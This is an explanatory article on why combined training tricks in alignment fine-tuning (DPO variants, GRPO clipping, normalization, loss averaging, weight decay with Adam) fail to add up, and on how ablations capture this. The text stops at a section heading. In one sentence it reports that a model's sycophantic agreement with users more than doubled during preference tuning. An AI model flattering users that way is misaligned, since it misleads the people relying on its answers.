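# Interaction effects when training tricks are combined in alignment fine-tuning

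## Training recipes, tricks and what an interaction is

Alignment fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as its developers intend. Developers assemble it from many small modifications, such as a different weighting in the loss function (the quantity that training drives down), a data filter, or a new optimizer setting. Papers usually justify each modification by the gain it produces on its own. An interaction effect is the amount by which one modification's effect changes when another is present. Because of these effects, a recipe that combines five improvements often gains less than the sum of their published gains, though it sometimes gains more and sometimes does worse than one of the five alone.

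### Stages, recipes and ablations

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of prediction to teach the model to imitate examples of good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes last, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each a reward, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well.

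*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such sequence in unusual detail, for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model then went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, preference tuning on 200,000 pairs, and RL on about 105,000 prompts. During RL, programs checked mathematics and code, and a second language model graded open-ended chat. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these last three stages took about 9 of the 56 days of training.

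The late stages are short but can change behaviour a good deal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during preference tuning and stayed elevated through RL. The rate also depended on which part of the preference data the run used.

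A recipe is the full set of choices that define a training run. For example, *WildTrace* (2026) lists the settings for its own Olmo 3 training runs. The preference stage uses a learning rate of one millionth with linear decay, batches of 32 and a coefficient β of 5. The RL stage uses 450 steps, 8 sampled answers per prompt and clipping thresholds of 0.2 and 0.272. A training trick is one optional modification to the procedure, such as making the clipping thresholds unequal. The baseline is the recipe with none of the tricks under study. An ablation is a training run that changes one or more parts of a recipe to see what they contribute. Researchers may add each trick alone, add tricks cumulatively, or remove them one at a time from the full recipe.

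### The DPO loss and its tricks

The older route to preference tuning has two steps. Developers fit a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people prefer, and then run RL against its scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Call the language model a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. The policy that solves the penalized RL problem fixes the reward of every answer, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the pairs themselves, the DPO loss:

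$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad h(y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a dataset of such triples. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to answer $y$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that reference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term $h(y)$ acts as an implicit reward for answer $y$, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected answer's.

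Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed this formula in three places at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\gamma\big)\big],\qquad s(y)=\beta\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,|y|$$

The new implicit reward $s(y)$ replaces $h(y)$. Length normalization divides each answer's log probability by its number of tokens, $|y|$, so that length alone no longer changes the reward. The margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. The new reward uses no reference policy, which saves memory. The motive for the change was a mismatch between training and use. Average log probability per token roughly guides generation, but after ordinary DPO, the preferred answer had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs.

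*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than ten variants of DPO and sorts their changes into seven kinds: length normalization, the margin, the reference policy, the link function (the curve that replaces $-\log\sigma$), a weight that varies from prompt to prompt, an added SFT term, and rejection sampling, which acts on the data by changing which answers become pairs.

### The GRPO objective and its tricks

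DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a cheaper form of an older RL method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which usually needs a second network about as large as the first to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several answers to the same question. Training maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}S_i\Big]$$

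$$S_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i},\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i}\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big\}$$

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_{i,t})},\qquad \hat{A}_{i}=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

For each question $q$, the model before the update, $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, generates a group of $G$ answers $o_1,\dots,o_G$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over questions and their groups. $S_i$ is the contribution of answer $i$, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, whose probability depends on the question and the tokens before it. $R_i$ is the answer's reward. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and is the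 same for every token in the answer. If two of eight answers are right and rewards are 1 or 0, the advantage is about 1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones.

The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is how much more or less probable a token has become since the model generated it. For a token in a good answer, the objective increases with this ratio up to $1+\varepsilon$ and is flat beyond that, so this term stops increasing the token's probability. For a token in a bad answer, the objective increases as the ratio falls to $1-\varepsilon$ and is flat below that. The last term is the KL penalty, where $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. DeepSeek used a $\beta$ of 0.04 and 64 answers per question.

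Five parts of this objective have attracted tricks.

- **Clipping range.** In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University raised only the upper limit, from 0.2 to 0.28. With both limits at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can climb no higher than 0.012 before the clip takes hold, while a token at 0.9 has all the room it needs. Rare tokens are where a model tries something new.
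- **Advantage normalization.** Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed the division by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with four right answers, that division doubles every advantage. With one right answer it triples them, so very hard and very easy questions carry extra weight.
- **Loss averaging.** The factor $1/|o_i|$ gives every answer the same total weight, however long it is. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens takes, and wrong answers tend to grow longer. The DAPO team divided by the total number of tokens in the group instead.
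- **KL penalty.** Both groups dropped it. As Liu and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the model where a learned reward model is accurate, and a program that checks answers against a rule has no such limited region.
- **Data filters.** When every answer in a group is right, or every one wrong, all the advantages are zero and the question teaches the model nothing. The DAPO team discarded such groups and kept sampling until the batch was full.

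The RL recipe of Olmo 3 includes a version of all five. Ettinger and colleagues list seven changes to plain GRPO because they count refilling the batch separately and add a correction for small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. They write that the length and cost of RL experiments kept them from ablating the full space of datasets and algorithmic choices. Turning each of the seven changes on or off gives 128 combinations. Their 7-billion-parameter run took about six days on their faster infrastructure, so running all the combinations one after another would take about two years.

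### The interaction of two tricks

Take two tricks, A and B, and an invented benchmark on which higher is better. Three of the four possible recipes have scores:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 40 | 43 |
| **With A** | 44 | ? |

A alone is worth 4 points and B alone 3. The interaction is

$$\text{interaction} = \text{both} - \text{A alone} - \text{B alone} + \text{baseline}$$

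It is what B adds in the presence of A, minus what B adds to the baseline. Swapping A and B gives the same number. The missing score decides which case applies:

| Combined score | Interaction | What B adds once A is in place | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0 | 3 | Additivity |
| 50 | +3 | 6 | Synergy |
| 44 | −3 | 0 | Substitution |
| 42 | −5 | −2 | Reversal |

Substitution can be partial. A combined score of 45 is higher than the score with either trick alone, so a paper could truthfully report it as a further improvement, but B adds only one point on top of A instead of the three it adds by itself.

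Ettinger and colleagues publish a real table of this kind, but it combines whole training stages instead of tricks. Averaged over ten benchmarks, their SFT model scores 70.1. Adding preference tuning gives 72.7, adding RL gives 71.9, and adding both gives 74.1, where additivity predicts 74.5. The average interaction is therefore −0.4, but it is +4.7 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and −3.3 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Each score comes from a single run, and the team filtered the RL prompts separately for each starting model. The −0.4 could easily be noise, and the two larger figures are suggestive at best.

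Whether two tricks interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose the baseline needs 600 GPU-hours to reach some target score, trick A cuts that to a half and trick B cuts it to a third. Pretraining researchers would call these compute multipliers of 2× and 3×. If neither trick interferes with the other, we would expect a combined multiplier of 6×, or 100 hours. On a log scale the effects add exactly, since log 2 + log 3 = log 6. In raw hours, A saves 300 and B saves 400, so adding the savings predicts a run of −100 hours. The interaction in hours is therefore 100 − 300 − 200 + 600 = 200, even though neither trick has interfered with the other in the ordinary sense.

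Accuracy raises a similar difficulty because it stops at 100%. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model scored 51.7% in 2024, and the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model later reached 96.2%. Two tricks that each add 3 points could together add 6 to the first score, but adding 6 to the second would give an impossible 102.2%. If each trick instead halves the number of errors, a model that starts at 96% accuracy reaches 98% with either trick and 99% with both. That is an interaction of −1 point in accuracy, but zero on a logarithmic scale of errors. When accuracy is near 100%, a combined gain smaller than the sum of the separate gains is therefore weak evidence that two tricks do the same job.

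Some interactions are present on any scale that keeps better scores above worse ones. If B helps the baseline but does nothing, or does harm, once A is in place, no such scale can make their effects additive. Synergy and partial substitution can depend on the choice of scale, so anyone claiming either needs to state the scale used.

### Why papers expect gains to add

The gain reported for a trick depends on the baseline, and baselines that share a name can differ. For DPO applied to the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report 40.3% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and the score corrects for length. Zhao and colleagues report 37.95% after one pass over their data, 41.88% after three, and 43.65% after further tuning. Their version of DPO with length normalization scores 44.27%, which is a gain of 6.3, 2.4 or 0.6 points over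 those three baselines. The gain they report is the 2.4 points, with three passes for both methods. The gap between baselines is wider in RL. The DAPO team's first GRPO run scored 30 on the 2024 AIME problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47 for RL on the same base model. *DAPO* reports its gains relative to the 30.

The notation also makes the tricks look independent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to RL after pretraining, presents the variants as GRPO "with one or two terms changed", which is accurate but suggests that each change can be added separately. The standard deviation and the clipping limit, for instance, appear in different parts of the formula. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, call such techniques "seemingly orthogonal" and note that papers recommend opposite choices for the same part of the formula, probably because their data,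 starting models and settings differ. Zhao's group hypothesized that the variants of DPO owe their success to "mathematically orthogonal" components, but after training the combinations, they reported that the components were "not empirically independent".

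## Why terms that look separate in a loss affect each other

Zhao and colleagues found that the components of DPO are orthogonal on paper but dependent in practice. This is possible because a loss function describes a single moment of training, while the trained model results from hundreds or thousands of updates. Each update is computed at the weights that earlier updates produced, scaled by an optimizer, and often based on text that the model itself wrote. Two terms can therefore affect each other through the weights, the optimizer or the generated text.

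### Curvature

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and a plain update moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. For any given weights, the gradient of A + B is the gradient of A plus the gradient of B. After one update, though, a run trained on A + B has different weights from a run trained on A alone, so even the gradient of A usually differs between the two runs.

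Let $g$ be the gradient of a loss at the starting point, $H$ its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the change in the gradient as the weights move) and $\eta$ the step size. The first step moves the weights by $-\eta g$. The gradient there is approximately $g-\eta Hg$, so two steps produce a total displacement of

$$\Delta = -2\eta g+\eta^2 Hg$$

For the combined loss, $g=g_A+g_B$ and $H=H_A+H_B$. Multiplying out $Hg$ gives four products. Two of them, $H_Ag_A$ and $H_Bg_B$, also occur in the separate runs. The other two are the interaction:

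$$\Delta_{A+B}-\Delta_A-\Delta_B=\eta^2\,(H_Ag_B+H_Bg_A)$$

A base loss that is present in all four runs cancels out.

In an example with one weight that starts at 0, A and B are the same loss, $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. With $\eta=0.1$, two steps on either loss move the weight to 0.19. Two steps on both move it to 0.36, which is 0.02 short of the sum, as the formula predicts. After 50 steps, either loss alone moves the weight to about 0.99 and both together move it to 1.00, so the interaction is −0.99. By then the losses are substitutes, because adding the second barely changes the weight.

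*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) contains the same expansion for successive batches of data. In that expansion, the cross-terms grow relative to the ordinary gradient terms in proportion to both the step size and the number of steps. The approximation holds only while the product of the two is small.

Curvature also matters when the model is scored. Even if the two displacements $d_A$ and $d_B$ add exactly, a score that is a curved function of the weights, with Hessian $H_E$, still has an interaction of about $d_A^{\top}H_E\,d_B$. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested something similar on nine language models of 82 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for 40 steps on one task at a time, added the weight changes for pairs of tasks, and compared the resulting shift in the network's internal activations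 with the sum of the two separate shifts. With the weight changes scaled down to 30%, the error stayed below their 15% threshold on every model. At full size, it exceeded the threshold on four of the nine and was about a third on three of those four. They measured one layer on 16 prompts, so the results are limited evidence about any particular trick, but they show that the effects of weight changes from quite short runs can fail to add.

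*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) argued that training on several tasks at once suffers when three conditions coincide: the gradients point in opposing directions, one is much larger than the other, and curvature is high. The larger gradient then sets the direction of the step, and because curvature is high, its task improves less than the gradient predicts and the other task worsens more. Opposing gradients may be uncommon in this setting, since *PiKE* (2025) reports that they rarely occur in large-scale language model training, where task gradients are mostly aligned or close to perpendicular. The tasks can still interact, because $H_Ag_B$ can be large even when the gradients agree, as they do perfectly in the one-weight example.

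### The optimizer

Language model training seldom uses plain gradient steps. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step the two averages contain a single gradient, so the result is $g/|g|$, and every weight moves by almost exactly the step size, whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose that for one weight loss A has a gradient of +1 and loss B a gradient of −0.4:

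| Loss | Gradient | Plain gradient step | Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −η | −η |
| B | −0.4 | +0.4η | +η |
| A + B | +0.6 | −0.6η | −η |

Under plain gradient descent, the steps from A and B add. Under Adam, B alone moves the weight a full step upward, but adding B to A changes nothing. If B's gradient were +0.4, B alone would still move the weight a full step, and adding it to A would still change nothing.

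*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) notes that Adam's step stays close to the sign of the gradient after an initial period. But noise weakens the effect. Suppose the rest of the loss contributes random gradients with an average of zero and a typical size of 5. The average step is then about 0.196η in size for A alone, 0.080η in the opposite direction for B alone, and 0.119η for both together, compared with the 0.116η that additivity predicts. This mechanism should therefore be strongest where gradients are consistent from batch to batch, and close to negligible where noise dominates.

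The best-documented case involves two ways of keeping weights small, an L2 penalty and weight decay. An L2 penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda'}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, while weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\lambda$ at each step without changing the loss. With plain gradient steps and learning rate $\eta$, the two are equivalent when $\lambda'=\lambda/\eta$. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that no value of $\lambda'$ reproduces weight decay under an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient separately.

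Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same number as the rest of the gradient. For example, suppose two weights both equal 1, their typical gradients are 1 and 0.1, and $\lambda'$ is 0.001. The penalty pulls the first weight toward zero by about 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.01η. Weight decay would shrink both at the same rate.

In image classification experiments, Loshchilov and Hutter reduced Adam's test error by a relative 15% when they replaced the L2 penalty with weight decay. The resulting optimizer, AdamW, is now standard. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes the reason for its advantage as not well understood and suggests that weight decay keeps different parts of the network rotating at balanced rates.

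In the same experiments, using an L2 penalty and gradient descent with momentum, the best combinations of learning rate and penalty strength lay along a diagonal when plotted. Starting from one of the ten best settings, changing either value alone made the results worse, while changing both could improve them. An L2 penalty and weight decay are mathematically equivalent for this optimizer, but writing the update as weight decay made the two settings much easier to tune separately, so part of an interaction can come from how the settings are defined.

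### Weight decay and normalization layers

Normalization layers rescale the numbers that pass through a network to a standard size. If one directly follows a layer with weights $w$, doubling $w$ leaves the normalized output unchanged. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) points out that an L2 penalty on $w$, which is meant to make the learned function simpler, then only shrinks the weights and leaves the function the same.

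When normalization cancels the scale of the weights, a penalty on their size affects the learning speed instead of limiting complexity. As the weights shrink, the gradient grows, and a step of a given size turns them further. The effective learning rate, meaning the rate measured against weights of length 1, is $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ for plain gradient steps and $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$ for Adam. Halving the weights' length quadruples the first and doubles the second.

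The best learning rate then depends on the penalty strength $\lambda$. Van Laarhoven derived that it is proportional to $1/\lambda$ for plain gradient steps and to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ for Adam, and runs on a small image classifier matched both closely. Quadrupling the penalty under Adam therefore halves the best learning rate, so an experiment that keeps the old rate tests both a stronger penalty and a learning rate twice the best value. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that the effective learning rate explains nearly all of the benefit of weight decay in networks with batch normalization.

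A third setting, the learning rate schedule, joins in during long runs. Defazio starts from the fact that the gradient of a normalized layer is perpendicular to its weights. With learning rate $\gamma$ and decay $\lambda$, the squared length of the weights $x$ therefore changes as

$$\lVert x_{t+1}\rVert^2=(1-\lambda\gamma)^2\lVert x_t\rVert^2+\gamma^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2$$

Setting the two lengths equal and dropping a tiny term gives the ratio at which training settles:

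$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\gamma}}$$

Most schedules lower the learning rate $\gamma$ toward zero. When it has fallen to a hundredth of its peak, the target ratio is ten times higher. In a run with a 120-million-parameter language model, the gradient more than doubled near the end. Defazio's correction multiplies the weight decay by $\gamma_t/\gamma_{\max}$, which keeps the ratio constant and also lowered the loss. The problem appeared when training on 200 billion tokens but not on 10 billion, a common length for comparing optimizers, so a short ablation would not have revealed it.

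Later work on pretraining finds the same dependence in other forms. According to *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026), fixing the length of the weights after every update beats weight decay under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually, but does worse than weight decay under a schedule that holds the rate constant for most of the run. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that stronger decay brings more frequent loss spikes under five different normalization schemes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the theory to replace the peak learning rate and the decay with two other quantities, the effective learning rate and the length at which the weights settle, which are tuned one after the other. Testing ten values of each would then take 20 runs instead of 100. The method assumes that rescaling the weights leaves the loss unchanged, which is only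 approximately true of real transformers.

Much of this may not carry over to alignment fine-tuning. At a learning rate of one millionth and a decay coefficient of 0.1, AdamW's decay shrinks the weights by about 0.01% over 1,000 steps, far too little to change the effective learning rate. But Adam rescales gradients the same way at every stage of training.

### The link function in DPO

In preference tuning the parts of the loss meet inside a curve. Let $D$ be the log-ratio gap of a pair: how far training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. The gradient of the DPO loss for that pair is

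$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta D)$ is the pair's weight. It starts at 0.5 and falls toward zero as the gap widens, so training gradually shifts toward pairs the model still gets wrong.

Suppose the gap is 20 nats, each answer has 200 tokens and $\beta$ is 0.1. Without length normalization, the weight is σ(−2) = 0.12, so the pair is mostly learned. With length normalization, the gap becomes 0.1 nats per token and the weight is σ(−0.01) = 0.50, almost the same as at the start of training. When both answers have the same length, dividing the gap by that length is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by it. Adding length normalization without changing $\beta$ therefore makes the intended change to how answers of different lengths are compared, but also unintentionally cuts the effective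 $\beta$ by a factor of 200.

For example, when Zhao and colleagues added length normalization to DPO, their best $\beta$ rose from 0.01 to 10. They describe searching only over $\beta$ at this point, but their listed settings show that the learning rate also rose, from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. The gain they report for length normalization therefore reflects all three changes. Retuning is probably the fairest way to test the trick, but the result does not show what happens when someone adds it to an existing recipe without changing anything else.

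The appropriate margin $\gamma$ also depends on length normalization. A pair's weight falls to one half when its gap $D$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$. For $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is 5 nats over the whole answer without length normalization. With it, the gap is 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats for a 200-token answer, which no sensible run would reach. In their runs, Zhao's group chose a margin of 0.001 without length normalization and 0.05 with it.

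The curve also shifts the balance between the DPO term and terms outside the curve as training progresses, even though their coefficients stay fixed. An SFT term with coefficient 0.1 raises the preferred answer's log probability with a constant weight of 0.1. At the start of training, the DPO term raises the same log probability with a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, half as much. Once the gap is 20 nats, the DPO weight has fallen to 0.012, and the SFT term is about eight times as strong.

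### Factors that multiply in GRPO

GRPO multiplies the advantage, the length factor and the clipped ratio together. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions. For example, if one of eight answers is wrong, its advantage changes from −0.875 to −2.65.

Now add length. Let the seven right answers have 200 tokens each and the wrong one 1,000, for a total of 2,400. The size of the weight on each token of the wrong answer, in ten-thousandths, is:

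| | Average within each answer | Average over all tokens in the group |
|---|---|---|
| **Divide by standard deviation** | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| **No division** | 1.1 | 3.6 |

Plain GRPO, in the top left cell, has a value of 3.3. Removing the division lowers it by 2.2, and averaging over tokens raises it by 7.7, so if the effects were additive, the two tricks together would give 8.8. The actual value is 3.6. The two corrections nearly cancel for this answer, but they would not for a different mix of lengths and scores.

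On a logarithmic scale the two changes add exactly, because they are factors of a product. But the loss adds that product to its other terms. Suppose every group has four right answers, so that dividing by the standard deviation doubles every advantage. If the reward term is the whole loss, Adam cancels the doubling almost completely. If the loss also contains a KL penalty, the doubling halves the penalty's weight relative to the reward, which weakens the constraint keeping the policy close to the reference policy.

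Clipping affects an update only when a probability ratio falls outside the clipping range. Just after the model generates a batch, every ratio is 1, which is inside any clipping range. Raising the upper limit therefore makes no difference to a recipe that makes one update per batch before generating new answers, apart from the effect of small numerical mismatches between the generation and training software. The limit can matter when a recipe splits the batch into several updates, because the ratios can move away from 1 after the first update.

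Filtering out questions that contribute no gradient can still change the weight of the remaining ones. One normalization studied in *Tricks or Traps?* (Liu et al.) subtracts the group's average reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose a batch has four questions with eight answers each, where three questions have only right answers and the fourth has four right and four wrong. The batch's standard deviation is 0.33, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.51. If a filter drops the three questions with only right answers and refills the batch with half-right ones, the standard deviation rises to 0.5 and the advantage becomes −1. The remaining question has lost a third of its weight. Dividing by the group's own standard deviation would have kept its advantages the same.

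### Answers that the model writes during training

The preference pairs in ordinary DPO are fixed before training starts. In on-policy RL, the model keeps generating new answers during training, so any trick that changes the model also changes the data that every other trick works on.

Clipping is a simple example. Suppose a token that leads to the right solution has a probability of 0.01, and ten batches in a row each raise it as far as clipping allows. With an upper limit of 0.2, its probability reaches 0.01 × 1.2¹⁰, or 0.06. With a limit of 0.28, it reaches 0.12. If the model can solve the question only through this token, the higher limit raises the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is right from 40% to 63%.

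If a higher clipping limit leads the model to new solutions, it also changes the effects of the other tricks. The filter for uniform groups discards fewer questions, and more groups contain one right answer out of eight, which is where dividing by the standard deviation matters most. If the new solutions are longer, the choice of loss averaging matters more too. These interactions aren't visible in the formula, where the clipping limit and the standard deviation don't depend on each other.

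The starting model matters for the same reason. When Liu and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of the same Qwen3 models, the aligned versions began RL with much higher accuracy and longer answers. The same normalization rule was therefore applied to a different distribution of rewards from the first batch onward. This mechanism probably limits the transfer of published RL gains more than any other, but its effect is the hardest to calculate because that requires knowing what the model will write next.

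### Substitutes and limits to improvement

Some tricks interact because they repair the same fault. Suppose a fault lowers the baseline score by 10 points, trick A removes 60% of it and trick B removes 50%. Their separate gains are 6 and 5, but together they cannot gain more than 10, so the interaction is negative however much their fixes overlap. If B fixes only cases that A also fixes, the combined gain is 6 and the interaction is −5. If the overlap is random, the combined gain is 8 and the interaction is −3. If the overlap is as small as possible, the combined gain is 10 and the interaction is −1.

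The formulas sometimes show in advance that two tricks are substitutes. A DPO variant can divide by length or subtract a penalty proportional to length, and Zhao and colleagues note that the two are equivalent for a suitable penalty, which may differ from prompt to prompt. They found a less obvious substitute in SimPO, which replaces the reference policy with a margin. In length-normalized DPO, the reference policy subtracts a different amount from the reward difference of each preference pair, while a margin subtracts the same amount from all of them. The margin can therefore be read as a crude reference policy, and adding it to a loss that already has a real one should help little. In their runs, adding a margin to DPO did not help.

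A change outside the loss can also do the same job as a term in it. For example, changing the numerical precision may remove the instability that a loss correction was meant to fix. Van Laarhoven found that rescaling the weights to length 1 after every update made the strength of the L2 penalty almost irrelevant.

Two tricks that push the same quantity in the same direction can overshoot its best value. Suppose a recipe's effective learning rate is four times too low, and each of two tricks quadruples it. Either trick alone corrects the rate, but both together make it four times too high, and the result may be no better than the baseline. Cutting the nominal learning rate to a quarter then restores the full benefit, but no more than one trick already gave. So adding the second trick reverses the gain from the first at fixed settings, while after re-tuning the two tricks substitute for each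 other. Measuring the interaction without re-tuning shows what happens when someone adds a trick to an existing recipe, while measuring it with re-tuning gives better evidence about whether the tricks do the same job. Papers do not always say which measurement they report.

### Limits of prediction

Theory can show that an interaction exists and sometimes its direction at a given step, but it can't predict the size of the effect on a benchmark after a real training run, and often can't predict its sign. Several mechanisms usually act at once and can have opposing effects. For instance, a higher clipping limit may leave the filter with fewer uniform groups to remove, which makes the two look like substitutes, but it also produces more of the uneven groups on which advantage normalization has its largest effect.

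The closest tests of whether these interactions can be predicted concern the order of training. Training on A and then B, instead of the reverse, changes the final weights by about $\eta^2(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B)$. The interaction between added losses contains the same two products but sums them, so these tests are indirect evidence about it. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used the expression for the difference to predict which order of two preference datasets would give the lower loss on a third. For DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the prediction was right 98.9% of the time after one step on each dataset and 72.2% after 20, compared with 50% for guessing. Real preference tuning takes thousands of steps.

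The prediction's accuracy also depended heavily on the optimizer. In Sweeney's pretraining-style trials with plain gradient steps, the prediction was right 81.5% of the time after 20 steps per dataset, compared with 57.1% with AdamW. The derivation assumes an optimizer without memory, and AdamW's running averages break that assumption. Sweeney left RL, where the model generates its own data, to future work.

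When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko computed the order effect from the same batches they trained on, the formula matched the measured change in the weights almost perfectly, with a median ratio of 1.002. When they estimated the effect on one sample of data, trained on a second and measured task performance on a third, the estimate failed to predict performance. The step size at which order began to matter also varied by three orders of magnitude between models and pairs of tasks, so a result for one pair is little help in predicting another.

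Two older findings suggest that better estimates of the same quantities would not be enough. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) shows that training often raises the curvature to about the highest level at which the step size is still stable. After that, the second-order approximation behind all of these formulas quickly diverges, while the real network continues to improve. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting gradients throughout training and found that their presence did not correlate well with model performance.

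## One-at-a-time ablations of preference tuning

Theory rarely predicts the size of an interaction, so researchers have to train models and compare their scores. In preference tuning, they usually change one trick at a time, but papers differ in which other tricks are already in use.

### The cube of combinations

The eight combinations of three tricks can be drawn as the corners of a cube, with the baseline at one corner and the full recipe, which uses all three tricks, at the opposite one. Each edge adds or removes one trick and leaves the other two unchanged. Each trick has four edges, one for each setting of the other two, and without interactions all four would show the same gain. The interaction of two tricks is the difference between the gains along two parallel edges of one face.

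With $k$ tricks there are $2^k$ corners, and each trick has $2^{k-1}$ edges. Three common ablations each cover a few of these edges, and each takes $k+1$ runs:

| Ablation | Edges it covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Add-one | Those that start at the baseline | Should someone who uses the baseline adopt this trick? |
| Cumulative | One path from the baseline to the full recipe | What did each step gain, in this order? |
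| Leave-one-out | Those that end at the full recipe | Can someone who uses the full recipe drop this trick? |

In the invented benchmark used earlier, the baseline scores 40 points, trick A alone scores 44, trick B alone scores 43, and both together score 44. An add-one ablation measures a gain of 4 points from A and 3 from B. A leave-one-out ablation measures a loss of 1 point from removing A and none from removing B, but a reader who dropped both tricks on that evidence would lose 4 points. A cumulative ablation gives gains of 4 points for A and 0 for B if A is added first, and 3 for B and 1 for A if B is added first.

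For three tricks, the gap between the add-one and leave-one-out results has a simple form:

$$\text{leave-one-out}(A)-\text{add-one}(A)=I_{AB}+I_{AC}+I_{ABC}$$

$I_{AB}$ is the interaction of A and B when C is absent, $I_{AC}$ is the interaction of A and C when B is absent, and $I_{ABC}$ is how much $I_{AB}$ changes when C is present. If the two ablations give effects for A that differ by more than the noise, A interacts with at least one other trick, but the gap alone is not enough to tell which. If the effects match, A may still interact with both B and C, because the interaction terms can cancel. Running both ablations covers all 8 on/off combinations of three tricks, but only 16 of the 128 combinations of seven.

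### Length normalization and its partners

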